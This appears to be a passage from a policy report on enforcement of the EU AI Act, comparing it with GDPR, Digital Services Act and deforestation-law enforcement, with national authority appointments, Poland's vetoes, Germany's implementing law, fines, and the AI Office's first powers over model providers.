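The Garante used much the same emergency power against OpenAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. OpenAI returned with changes for the whole EU, while DeepSeek stayed out of the Italian app stores and changed little elsewhere. OpenAI wanted to stay in the market and could satisfy the Garante with a notice, a form and an age check. Once it had built the form, offering it only to Italians would have saved very little. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, and it stored users' data in China, which would have been much harder to change. Two cases are too few to tell whether the companies' attitudes or the difficulty of complying mattered more.

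Other authorities' actions probably also mattered. Several large countries began investigating OpenAI within weeks, so it could expect more orders like Italy's. DeepSeek faced many questions, but its app became unavailable in the app stores of only one country. When a company has no base in the EU, the GDPR has no procedure that automatically extends one authority's order to the rest of the EU. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a similar ban on a hiring tool would force other countries to follow or object.

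A lead authority doesn't need other regulators to join in. The promises X and Meta made to the DPC covered users across the European Economic Area. Acting early also helps, because it is much harder to undo a model that a company has already trained. Meta had not yet started training when it agreed to pause, and the companies that dropped private messages in 2026 had only planned to use them.

"Everywhere" here means everywhere in Europe, as X promised nothing about its American users' posts. A company can also avoid the argument by launching late or not at all. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a study that found such delays. A company that holds a product back from the whole EU treats all member states alike, but no authority has made the product safer.

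### How far data protection still reaches the models

The GDPR lets national authorities influence general-purpose models, but only where personal data is involved. An authority can stop a company from training on private messages, or question it about false statements a chatbot makes about a real person. Only the AI Office, under the AI Act, can demand better tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons or evades human control.

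At national level, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is also the main regulator for most of the large American companies. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reported in September that its AI-related contacts with companies rose significantly between 2021 and 2025. Other national authorities can object to the DPC's draft decisions, but much of its influence on AI training has come through promises negotiated with companies, which do not go through that procedure. Those authorities have more freedom in dealing with companies that have no EU base, at least until the company opens one, and with businesses in their own country that use a model.

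Under Opinion 28/2024, a data protection authority could in principle order a company to delete a model that the AI Office considers fully compliant with the AI Act, and the Act gives the AI Office no power to overrule the order. This is the strongest power in the opinion and the least likely to be used soon, because after the ruling in Rome an authority would want to be very sure of its legal competence before issuing such an order.

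## The Digital Services Act and the Commission's proceedings against late states

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the existing EU law that divides enforcement most like the AI Act. The Commission supervises the largest online platforms and search engines, and national authorities supervise the others. Every country had to name an authority and give it the necessary powers by 17 February 2024, but at least 14 of the 27 were late. The Commission's response is the best guide so far to what a government risks if it neglects the AI Act.

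### Who supervises which platform

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform or search engine is "very large" if 45 million people, about 10% of the EU's population, use it each month. The Commission decides which services meet that test. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026. The Commission therefore now supervises ChatGPT under both the DSA and the AI Act.

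Only the Commission can enforce the special duties of very large platforms, such as assessing the risks they create for society. All other platforms answer to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where they have their main establishment. A marketplace based in Warsaw answers to Poland's coordinator even for what it sells in Spain.

Coordinators also have duties involving the largest platforms. They take complaints from users who live in their country and vet researchers who want access to platforms' data. They also give some organisations the status of "trusted flagger", which requires platforms to deal with those organisations' reports of illegal content first.

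### How the Commission takes a country to court

Infringement proceedings are the Commission's main formal means of making a government name an authority. Benešová, Březinová and colleagues (2026), in *Zpráva o činnosti vládního zmocněnce pro zastupování České republiky před Soudním dvorem*, the annual report of the Czech government's agent before the Court of Justice, describe the steps:

1. **Letter of formal notice.** The Commission sets out the suspected breach, and the government usually has two months to reply.
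2. **Reasoned opinion.** The Commission states formally that the country is breaking EU law. The government usually has another two months, and the Court will later judge the situation as it stood when that period ended.
3. **Referral.** The Commission sues the country at the Court of Justice.
4. **First judgment.** The Court declares that the country has broken EU law. It normally can't impose a financial penalty at this point.
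5. **Second referral.** If the country ignores the judgment, the Commission sends another letter and can then sue again, this time without a reasoned opinion. The Court can now impose a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both.

The Commission doesn't have to start these proceedings. Under the Court's settled case law, a citizen who complains about a government can neither force the Commission to act nor challenge its refusal.

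Most cases end before the Commission sues. It opened 931 proceedings against Czechia between 2004 and the end of 2025, and only 39 led to a lawsuit. It withdrew 12 of those lawsuits because Czechia fixed the problem while the case was running. The Commission also doesn't always sue as soon as it decides to. At the end of 2025, it had decided to sue Czechia in three open cases, but only one was before the Court.

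### Why ignoring a regulation costs less

A first judgment normally brings no penalty, but Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Court to impose one straight away if a country has failed to notify the measures that write a directive into national law. In 2025 the Court used this power over a directive protecting whistleblowers, ordering Germany to pay €34 million and Czechia €2.3 million.

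The AI Act and the DSA are regulations, so the exception doesn't cover them. A country that names no AI authority would normally have to pay only after it lost in court, failed to comply with the judgment and lost again.

The difference also affects governments that comply at the last minute. They used to avoid a fine over a late directive by passing the law before the judgment. In 2017 the Commission announced that it would stop withdrawing such cases and would ask for a lump sum covering the past delay. In other cases it still withdraws the lawsuit once the country has complied, as Benešová and colleagues explain. A government that is three years late with a directive and complies a week before the Court rules should therefore still expect a fine, while one that is equally late in setting up its AI authority would probably pay nothing.

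A fine of €2.3 million is trivial in a national budget, so money can't be the only reason governments respond to the Commission. Ministers may also dislike losing in court. But a second judgment can be expensive. In 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay a lump sum of €200 million, plus daily penalties, for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum.

### The late states

The Commission acted quickly at first. On 24 April 2024, 67 days after the deadline, it sent letters to six countries (European Commission, *Commission calls on Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia to designate*, 2024). Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had no coordinator. Cyprus, Czechia and Portugal had each named one but not given it the powers it needed, including the power to impose penalties.

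Six more letters followed on 25 July. Golunova (2024), in *Infringement proceedings against six EU member states for their failure to designate*, reports that only Belgium in this group still had no coordinator. It first needed an agreement between the federal state and its language communities, and then parliament went into recess. The Dutch coordinator was working provisionally but couldn't recognise trusted flaggers or certify the bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms.

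On 7 May 2025 the Commission referred five countries to the Court and sent Bulgaria a reasoned opinion, according to MLex's *Five EU countries referred to top court for digital rulebook enforcement failure* (2025). None of the five had set penalties for breaking the DSA, and Poland had still not properly named a coordinator. All five were still in breach in January 2026, according to Polskie Radio's *EU urges Poland to adopt Digital Services Act* (2026). The Court doesn't appear to have ruled on any of the five cases in the 19 months since the referral.

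The table also includes four countries that missed a similar deadline under the EU's deforestation law. The numbers in brackets are months since the deadline.

| Country | Deadline missed | Letter of formal notice | Next known step | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Slovakia | DSA, 17 February 2024 | 24 April 2024 (2.2) | None | Complied in 2024 |
| Cyprus, Portugal | DSA, 17 February 2024 | 24 April 2024 (2.2) | Referral, 7 May 2025 (14.6) | In breach in January 2026 |
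| Czechia | DSA, 17 February 2024 | 24 April 2024 (2.2) | Referral, 7 May 2025 (14.6) | In breach in January 2026, with a bill before parliament |
| Poland | DSA, 17 February 2024 | 24 April 2024 (2.2) | Referral, 7 May 2025 (14.6) | Coordinator at work since 6 November 2026 (32.7); further law vetoed |
| Spain | DSA, 17 February 2024 | 25 July 2024 (5.2) | Referral, 7 May 2025 (14.6) | In breach in January 2026 |
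| Belgium, Croatia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | DSA, 17 February 2024 | 25 July 2024 (5.2) | No referral in May 2025 | Not among the countries reported in breach in January 2026 |
| Bulgaria | DSA, 17 February 2024 | Before May 2025 | Reasoned opinion, 7 May 2025 (14.6) | Reasoned opinion |
| Bulgaria, Greece, Malta, Poland | Deforestation law, 30 December 2023 | 19 November 2026 (34.7) | Replies due in January 2027 | Letter of formal notice |

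The Commission did not open proceedings against every late country. Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2024), began work on 14 May 2024, almost three months after the deadline, but Germany received no letter in either round. The Commission may have seen that the German law was nearly ready. Golunova writes that the April letters went to countries where the Commission expected considerable delays.

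The five countries the Commission took to Court don't fit the "worlds of compliance" well. Czechia, Portugal and Spain belong to three different worlds in Falkner and Treib's scheme. Sweden, which they placed among the most law-abiding countries, also received a letter. Specific obstacles explain more, such as Poland's president and the negotiations between Belgium's governments.

### Poland's two vetoes

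Poland is the best-documented case, and domestic politics caused most of its delay. A new government took office in December 2023, two months before the deadline, and began consulting on a bill in January. The bill didn't reach parliament until September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill implementing the Digital Services Act and designating national competent authorities*. Poland was therefore already a year and a half late before any veto.

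The referral did lead the government, six days later, to make the head of the telecoms regulator, UKE, temporary coordinator. But the role was very limited. UKE's *Digital Services Coordinator* lists six tasks, such as receiving information about the Commission's decisions and attending meetings of the European board of coordinators. None of them involved handling complaints or supervising Polish companies.

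In January 2026 President Karol Nawrocki vetoed the bill that would have created a proper coordinator. He objected to a different part of the bill, which would have allowed officials to order the removal of online content. He called this "administrative censorship" and compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content* (2026). Seavon (2026), in *Poland's DSA Veto Shows How National Politics Can Stall EU Tech Rules*, sees a similarity between this criticism and American attacks on the DSA.

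The government then tried again with two separate laws. On 25 September Nawrocki signed the first, which allowed the head of UKE to become the permanent coordinator (Money.pl, *Polska wprowadza kluczowe prawo. Jest podpis prezydenta*, 2026). The head of UKE took up the role on 6 November (UKE, 2026). A week later Nawrocki vetoed another implementing law (Nasz Dziennik, *Prezydent zawetował ustawę wdrażającą Akt o usługach cyfrowych (DSA)*, 2026), apparently the bill passed in October that would have given UKE further enforcement responsibilities.

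Poland's president seems to have accepted the naming of an authority once it was in a separate law. A government that puts its AI authority in the same bill as something more controversial takes the same risk Poland's government took in January.

### How long the Commission waits

The deforestation law, also a regulation, bans products such as timber, coffee and rubber from the EU market if their production caused deforestation. By 30 December 2023, countries had to name the authorities that enforce it. The Commission sent its letters almost three years later, on 19 November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria had named authorities for every product except rubber. Greece, Malta and Poland had named none or had not told the Commission about them.

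Excluding Bulgaria's DSA case, whose letter has no exact date, the Commission sent 16 letters under the two laws. Six came after 2.2 months, six after 5.2 and four after 34.7. The median is 5.2 months and the mean 11.4, but neither is much use as a forecast, because the letters went out on only three days and so amount to three observations that are very far apart.

The gap is probably explained by when companies' duties begin. The DSA applied in full from the day of the deadline, so a missing coordinator mattered immediately. The EU twice postponed companies' duties under the deforestation law, the second time to 30 December 2026 for larger companies. The Commission sent its letters 41 days before that date. It may have seen little point in pressing governments to appoint inspectors earlier, when companies had no duties to enforce.

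The Commission opens cases over late directives faster and more regularly. The Brussels Times' *EU launches legal action as countries miss key green, health policy deadlines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it sent letters to ten countries that had missed a 9 April deadline to write into national law a directive protecting workers from lead and other harmful substances. But once the DSA cases had started, they moved at a similar pace to those over directives. The Commission aims to take a country to court within 12 months of opening a case over a late directive. In the DSA cases, it took about nine months to refer Spain and just over 12 to refer the other four countries.

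The AI Act's deadline for naming national authorities was 2 August 2025. On the DSA's timetable, the Commission would have sent its first letters to late states in October 2025 and made its first court referrals in October 2026. On the deforestation law's timetable, it would send the first letters in June 2028, six months after the high-risk rules for hiring tools begin. If it waits until shortly before companies' main duties start, it would send them in autumn 2027. It has a reason to act sooner, because the AI Act's bans and transparency duties already apply.

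A fine would come much later. The Commission sued over the whistleblower directive in 2023 and won in 2025, so a court case of this kind takes about two years. A fine would require two such cases, plus 14.6 months before the first referral and a few months for a second round of letters between the cases. The total is about five and a half years, which for the AI Act means early 2031. This estimate is rough and probably optimistic, because Hungary's €200 million penalty came three and a half years after the judgment it had ignored, compared with the two years and a few months assumed here.

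### Did central supervision make the delays harmless?

The Commission can mostly enforce the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms even where national authorities are late. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate advertising archive and denying researchers access to public data (European Commission, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). Five countries still had no coordinator with full powers at the time. The decision covers users in Poland as well as Ireland, and the Commission didn't need Poland's help to take it.

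In May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) explains that the case relied partly on data from customs and market surveillance authorities. These are different national bodies from the coordinators, but the Commission would have had weaker evidence without their tests. Central enforcement probably needs some national authorities, though it can manage without others.

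The delays did more harm to people who needed a coordinator in their own country. Polish researchers had no national coordinator to complain to when a platform refused them data. A Polish charity couldn't become a trusted flagger, because only its own country's coordinator can grant that status. The Commission also hears less about what platforms do in countries where users have nowhere to send their complaints.

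The gap in supervision is clearest for smaller platforms. Neither the Commission nor other countries' coordinators can step in for a missing coordinator, so a small platform based in Poland had no DSA supervisor with real powers anywhere in the EU for more than two and a half years. The amount of illegal content that stayed online as a result is unknown because nobody was in a position to count it.

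A missing national authority would do less damage abroad under the AI Act than under the DSA, because other countries' authorities can still act on their own markets. It could do more damage inside the late country. Under the DSA, the Commission supervises the platforms where most people spend their time online, but the AI Office doesn't supervise most of the companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring tools.

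Complaints could face the same problem as under the DSA. If a government hasn't named a single point of contact, its authorities can't use the formal procedure for asking the AI Office to act against a model maker's chatbot. The government's delay would then weaken supervision of the products the EU oversees centrally, as well as those it left to the member states.

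## National authorities for the AI Act: who has appointed them, and with what powers

By 2 August 2025, every EU government had to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority under the AI Act. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the notified bodies that certify some high-risk products. A country with several market surveillance authorities must choose one of them as its single point of contact. Governments also had to adopt rules on penalties.

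Most governments missed the deadline. By December 2026 at least ten of the 27 member states had appointed both kinds of authority: the nine that the Future of Life Institute counted in June, and Germany, whose law took effect in July.

### Sixteen months of appointments

Governments first had the easier task of listing, by 2 November 2024, the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can demand documents about high-risk systems. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Malta and Portugal did so in time, according to the consultancy Publyon. All 27 member states have now published a list, ranging from a single body in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

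A week before the August 2025 deadline, most governments were again behind schedule, Pinto found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). Many had not announced their choice of authorities, and others had announced it but not put it into law.

Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline. Italy's followed on 10 October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's on 1 January 2026. Ireland and Hungary appointed their authorities in 2025 through government regulations, which don't need a vote in parliament. Germany's parliament passed its law on 11 June 2026 and the upper house, which represents the federal states, approved it on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The law took effect on 29 July, four days before the Act's transparency duties began.

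In June, the Future of Life Institute put 12 countries in a middle category, "partial clarity", which covers very different situations. Poland's lower house had just passed a bill. Portugal had only a secretary of state's announcement from September 2025 and hadn't identified a notifying authority. Six countries had appointed no authorities: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Austria had still listed 19 bodies for fundamental rights and Belgium 20, which suggests that listing existing bodies is much easier than giving one of them new powers.

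Even countries counted as having appointed their authorities may not have finished doing so. The Danish newspaper B.T., in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet designated national supervision, although a Danish law had named three market surveillance authorities a year earlier. Both could be true if the law covers only the rules that applied in 2025 and not the transparency duties that had just taken effect.

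### Why the lists disagree

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the official list of contact points, named eight countries in spring 2026: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Only five of them are among the nine that the Future of Life Institute considered clear in June. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had appointed authorities but weren't on the Commission's list. The list marked Slovenia's appointment as pending, although its law had been in force since November. It didn't mark Latvia's as pending, although the institute knew only of a ministry report recommending the appointment.

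Much of this is probably due to delayed paperwork. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found that some authorities named in national laws were not yet in the Commission's databases because formal notification was still under way. The list showed a dash for Denmark's contact point, so anyone relying on it would not have known whom to contact.

Other counts differ because they measure something else. Cullen International surveyed 19 countries in April 2026 and found a national AI law in force in only three (Denmark, Finland and Italy). Nine more had bills. Ireland didn't count as having a law, although it had appointed more authorities than most. Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory* separates authorities that governments have officially designated from those they have only proposed, which matters for enforcement because a proposed authority can't issue orders.

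Estimates of the total number of authorities differ even more. Cabas Arráiz lists 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 countries, including Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, includes the authorities that already inspect toys, lifts, medical devices and other regulated products, since they become responsible for the AI inside them. Cabas Arráiz's list is a better guide to who will examine a hiring tool, but it must be incomplete, because Ireland alone has 15 authorities.

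Labels such as "centralised" are also unreliable. Cabas Arráiz calls about a quarter of the 30 countries centralised, including Germany and the Netherlands. But Germany's law divides the work among many federal and state bodies, and the Dutch draft names ten authorities.

### Eight national designs

The table shows how eight governments have organised the work. For France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland, it gives the position in June 2026.

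| Country | Legal position | Who checks AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Ministerial regulation in force since 2025 | 15 existing bodies; a new National AI Office was due to coordinate them from August 2026 |
| Italy | Law in force since October 2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Hungary | Government decree of 2025 | Minister for Enterprise Development |
| Germany | Law in force since July 2026 | Federal Network Agency, with financial, product and state authorities |
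| France | Bill | Existing authorities, coordinated by the directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control |
| Netherlands | Draft law published in April 2026 | Ten sectoral authorities, coordinated by the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate |
| Spain | Agency created in 2023; further law in draft | Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency and sectoral authorities |
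| Poland | Bill passed by the lower house in June 2026 | A new Commission on Development and Safety of AI |

These laws mostly organise enforcement and don't add rules for companies. Simmons & Simmons note that Germany's law creates no duties beyond the Act's own. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. He concludes that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do.

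The choice of authority affects what inspectors are likely to notice. Suppose a hiring tool marks down older applicants. In Italy, the tool would fall to a cybersecurity agency, in Hungary to an enterprise minister and in Germany to a regulator of telecoms, energy and other networks. Under the drafts in Luxembourg and Latvia, it would fall to the data protection authority and probably the consumer protection authority. All of these authorities can hire people who understand discrimination, but few will have many such staff at the start. Falkner and Treib found the same weakness among labour inspectors.

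Communications regulators are the most common choice for lead authority. They lead, or are expected to lead based on plans and announcements, in 11 of the 27 EU countries, including Sweden and Cyprus. They are used to dealing with large technology companies, and several supervise platforms under the Digital Services Act. That experience will probably help them more with chatbots and deepfake labels than with AI used in exams or credit scoring.

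The authorities also differ in how independent they are. The Act requires them to work independently, impartially and without bias, but according to Simmons & Simmons, legal scholars disagree about whether that means the "complete independence" that data protection authorities have. Hungary's authority is a government minister. Ireland's first contact point was the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, who is also one of the country's four notifying authorities. Spain's agency is autonomous but belongs to a government department.

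If economic interests affect enforcement, they can do so most directly where the authority is a minister, who can weigh jobs and investment against a case without having to put pressure on a regulator. This doesn't mean that Hungary's minister will be lenient with companies, and there are no cases to judge by yet.

Ireland's design has a different weakness, because a company that sells its product to banks, hospitals and employers could have to deal with several of the 15 regulators. The regulators know their sectors, and some have new responsibilities for high-risk AI in finance and law enforcement, as Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* explains. How well the design works will depend heavily on the new coordinating office.

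Staff and budget figures would be more informative than organisation charts. Article 70 requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, infrastructure and permanently available expert staff. Before the deadline, Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department, wrote to governments asking for a full list of their authorities, what each is responsible for, and details of their finances and staff. The Future of Life Institute's tracker covers every member state but has no staff or budget figures for any of them, so readers cannot use it to tell a well-staffed authority from a poorly staffed one.

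### How Germany divides enforcement again

Germany's is the most detailed of these laws, and it shows how much division can remain inside one country. The official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published it as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Federal Network Agency, or Bundesnetzagentur, is responsible unless the law names somebody else, which it does often:

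- The financial supervisor, BaFin, handles systems directly connected with regulated financial activities at the companies it supervises.
- The existing product authorities handle AI related to regulated products such as toys and lifts.
- State authorities oversee AI that the states' own public bodies provide or use, including schools and police forces. They also oversee media companies that use AI for journalism or advertising.
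- A special chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur handles high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, justice and elections.

If schools in Bavaria and Hamburg use the same software to mark exams, each state's authority supervises its own schools, while the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the company that sells the software. The AI Act divides supervision of a model maker's chatbot between the AI Office and national authorities in the same way.

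In March 2026 Germany's upper house, which represents the states, asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to cover AI in regulated products as well, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). State bodies do much of Germany's product inspection, so the states probably wanted to avoid training AI experts in each body. The final law left the work with the product authorities.

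A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur gives the other authorities expert help on request and encourages them to answer legal questions consistently, but it can't settle disagreements. Simmons & Simmons point out that the law, unlike the GDPR, has no binding procedure for conflicts between authorities.

The special chamber is "completely independent" by law and takes no instructions. Its three members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents, who have no such guarantee when they make the agency's other decisions about AI. The chamber's legality is also in some doubt. The AI Act lets governments assign oversight of these sensitive systems to an authority "designated" under the conditions for data protection authorities in policing. Simmons & Simmons explain that this wording could require an existing authority, and Germany created the chamber as a new one. Other language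 versions of the Act leave more room for a new authority. A police force that loses a case before the chamber could argue in court that the chamber is unlawful.

Supervision is weakest for the tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that their AI breaks the Act, it can use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. It can set the ministry a deadline, but if the ministry does not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case, even though the case concerns its own tax administration.

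Some of the German arrangements should help enforcement. People can send any complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur. If another market surveillance authority is responsible, the agency must forward the complaint and tell the person where it went. Whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act have legal protection. Foreign authorities have one place to write to, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*. Germany can now send the AI Office formal requests about a model maker's own products.

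### The same maximum fines, with different exceptions

Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and at €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and transparency rules. The cap is whichever of the two amounts is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The Act sets no minimum, so fines could vary between countries as widely as they do under the GDPR.

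National law determines what the Act leaves open. For example, the Act allows fines to be imposed by courts rather than regulators, as happens in Denmark under the GDPR.

Governments also set the fines for breaches that Article 99 doesn't cover. Germany chose a maximum of €50,000 for these breaches, which include skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and some companies, including banks that score people's credit, must carry out this assessment before they use certain high-risk systems. A thorough assessment would probably cost a large bank more than €50,000.

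German law allows no fines against public bodies, though an authority could still order a job centre, for example, to stop using an unlawful system. Public bodies are the main organisations that have to carry out these assessments, so most German organisations that skip one would not be fined. Simmons & Simmons doubt that the Act permits this exemption. The Act requires governments to decide "to what extent" authorities may fine public bodies, which arguably lets them lower the fines but not abolish them. The GDPR, by contrast, explicitly lets governments exempt public bodies.

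The assessment duty begins on 2 December 2027, and the Commission is preparing a common template. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, organisations must use it and send the results to their market surveillance authority. This will make the assessments easier to compare across countries, but it won't make it easier to compare the consequences of failing to do one.

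National courts could also treat identical companies differently. Germany's highest civil and criminal court has accepted that a good compliance system can reduce a company's fine. The new German law excludes the general provisions that case law is based on, and Simmons & Simmons think it is unclear whether judges will still reduce fines for this reason.

The effect of an appeal also varies, even within Germany. An appeal doesn't suspend an order against AI in a regulated product such as a medical device. For other systems the ordinary rules apply, and an appeal usually suspends the order unless the authority justifies immediate enforcement. A seller might therefore keep selling a hiring tool in Germany throughout a court case, even after another country had taken it off the market.

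### Sandboxes and tests on real people

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every country to have at least one by 2 August 2026. Germany wrote that date into its law and gave priority to small companies, universities and research institutions. Lithuania had launched pilots by June.

Sandboxes could reduce divergence or spread it. A company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for violations during the test. Afterwards it gets a report on what it did, which authorities elsewhere must take into account in its favour. The whole EU benefits from the first authority's work if the sandbox is rigorous, but a report from a lax sandbox makes the next authority's job harder.

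The Act also allows companies to test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, for instance on job applicants, under a plan that the market surveillance authority approves. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't recognise approval by silence, where companies must wait for an answer. Germany follows the standard 30-day rule.

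If an authority is understaffed, tests would therefore go ahead without anybody having read the plan in countries where the authority's silence counts as approval, and would be stuck in a queue in countries where it doesn't. Companies could reasonably prefer to test in the first group, where a shortage of staff weakens protection most.

### Do the compliance theories explain who was late?

The table below sorts the 27 countries by Falkner and Treib's "worlds of compliance" and by the June count, updated for Germany, and the result is odd.

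| World | Both authorities appointed | Partly settled | None appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Denmark, Finland | Sweden | None |
| Domestic politics | Germany | Netherlands, Spain | Austria, Belgium |
| Transposition neglect | None | France, Luxembourg, Portugal | Greece |
| Dead letters | Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Slovenia | Czech Republic, Slovakia | None |
| Not classified | Cyprus, Lithuania, Malta | Latvia, Poland, Romania | Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia |

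The "dead letters" countries did about as well at appointing authorities as the law-abiding Nordic ones. This is consistent with their record, because their main problem was weak application. If that pattern holds, prompt appointments in Hungary or Italy are very weak evidence of what their inspectors will do, though the group has only six countries.

A country's record on the Digital Services Act is a much better guide. At least 14 countries were late in setting up a coordinator for that law, and only one of them, Cyprus, was among the nine that had both AI authorities in June 2026. The other eight were among the 13 countries not known to have been late. If lateness under the two laws were unrelated, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The likely reason is that countries face the same obstacles under both laws. Belgium again has to divide powers among its governments,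 and Poland again needs a bill that its president will sign.

Neither administrative capacity nor size explains the appointment dates well. Estonia runs some of the most advanced digital public services in Europe but had appointed no authorities, while Cyprus and Malta had finished. Among the five most populous members, only Italy had both authorities by June. That fits Börzel's finding that powerful states break more rules, but small countries were spread across all three columns.

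Four of the five countries with the most violations in her data were late, the exception being Italy. That is weak support, because 18 of the 27 member states were late.

Having many authorities doesn't seem to have caused much delay. Ireland named 15 and Finland also spread the work widely, and both finished before countries that planned to rely mainly on one regulator. Avoiding a long legislative process probably helped more. Ireland and Hungary used government regulations, while the French, Dutch, Czech and Polish plans depended on bills. This matches Börzel's finding that violations are more common where parliaments have more say over implementation, although Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia managed to pass laws.

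Using existing bodies also helped. All nine countries in the June count did so, while Poland proposed a new commission. A new body takes longer to create, but its staff may work only on AI. An existing regulator can be appointed quickly and then treat AI as its lowest priority for years. Spain's specialised agency dates from 2023, well before the deadline, but the law that would complete the Spanish system was still a draft in June 2026.

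An early appointment is a poor predictor of active enforcement. Ireland had a data protection authority in place on the GDPR's first day, but its largest cases were still slow. A late appointment is a better predictor of weak enforcement, at least in the short run, because a country without an authority can't enforce the bans and transparency duties that already apply, and it loses time to recruit before the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. Even so, a government that appoints a well-funded authority in early 2027 could still end up enforcing more actively than one that named a ministry in 2025 and hired no staff.

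### No court cases and few signs of action

The Commission warned on its website that it could start infringement proceedings against governments that missed the August 2025 deadline to appoint authorities. By early December 2026, sixteen months later, it does not appear to have opened any. By the same point under the Digital Services Act, it had decided to take five countries to court. It still pursues governments over missing authorities in other areas, and EUbusiness reports such cases under the EU's deforestation rules.

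Germany suggested giving governments a longer deadline, or a pause before any proceedings. It had an obvious interest in the idea because it was almost a year late itself. The Commission's inaction has given late governments much the same benefit as a formal pause. The argument for patience was reasonable while the EU was still negotiating the 2026 amendment, but it has been weaker since August, when the amendment was in force and the transparency duties had begun.

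Little national enforcement is visible so far. Uuk reports that member states exchanged experiences of market surveillance, sandboxes and banned practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, but mentions no national order or fine. Lack of time, rather than neglect, may explain this. Most authorities have had the power to act on chatbot notices and deepfake labels for four months at most, and an investigation that began in August could easily still be open.

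Better information should be available in 2027. Market surveillance authorities must report to the Commission every year, and the German chamber must send parliament its first report by 31 March. That report will cover only 2026, when the high-risk rules, the chamber's main responsibility, did not yet apply.

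## The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office was quicker than most national authorities to use its new powers. It sent its first formal questions to model providers on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after the powers took effect. By early December, the Commission was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. No national authority can take over if this enforcement is slow or lenient.

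### What the Office can demand of a model provider

The Office had a year of informal contact with providers before it could compel them to do anything. In European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of questions and answers, officials describe these "technical compliance dialogues" as still their first choice. They may turn to the formal powers when talking isn't enough:

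- **Information (Article 91).** The Office can demand a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents don't settle the matter, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can only request risk reduction after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
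- **Fines (Article 101).** The limit of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million also applies to providers that give misleading answers, refuse access to a model or ignore a requested measure.

A structured dialogue normally comes before a corrective measure, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The provider can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding.

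People disagree about how far the third power goes. On 7 September Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, said in MLex (2026) that the Office could not restrict models from the European market and that fines were the most it could do. Four days later Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The wording of Article 93 explains part of the disagreement. It allows the Commission to "request" a withdrawal, and a provider that refuses risks a fine, but it gives the Office no way to remove the model itself. A provider that has published a model's weights also can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, even if it is willing to.

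### The August requests

News reports gave different accounts of who received the first requests, largely because the Commission was asking about two subjects.

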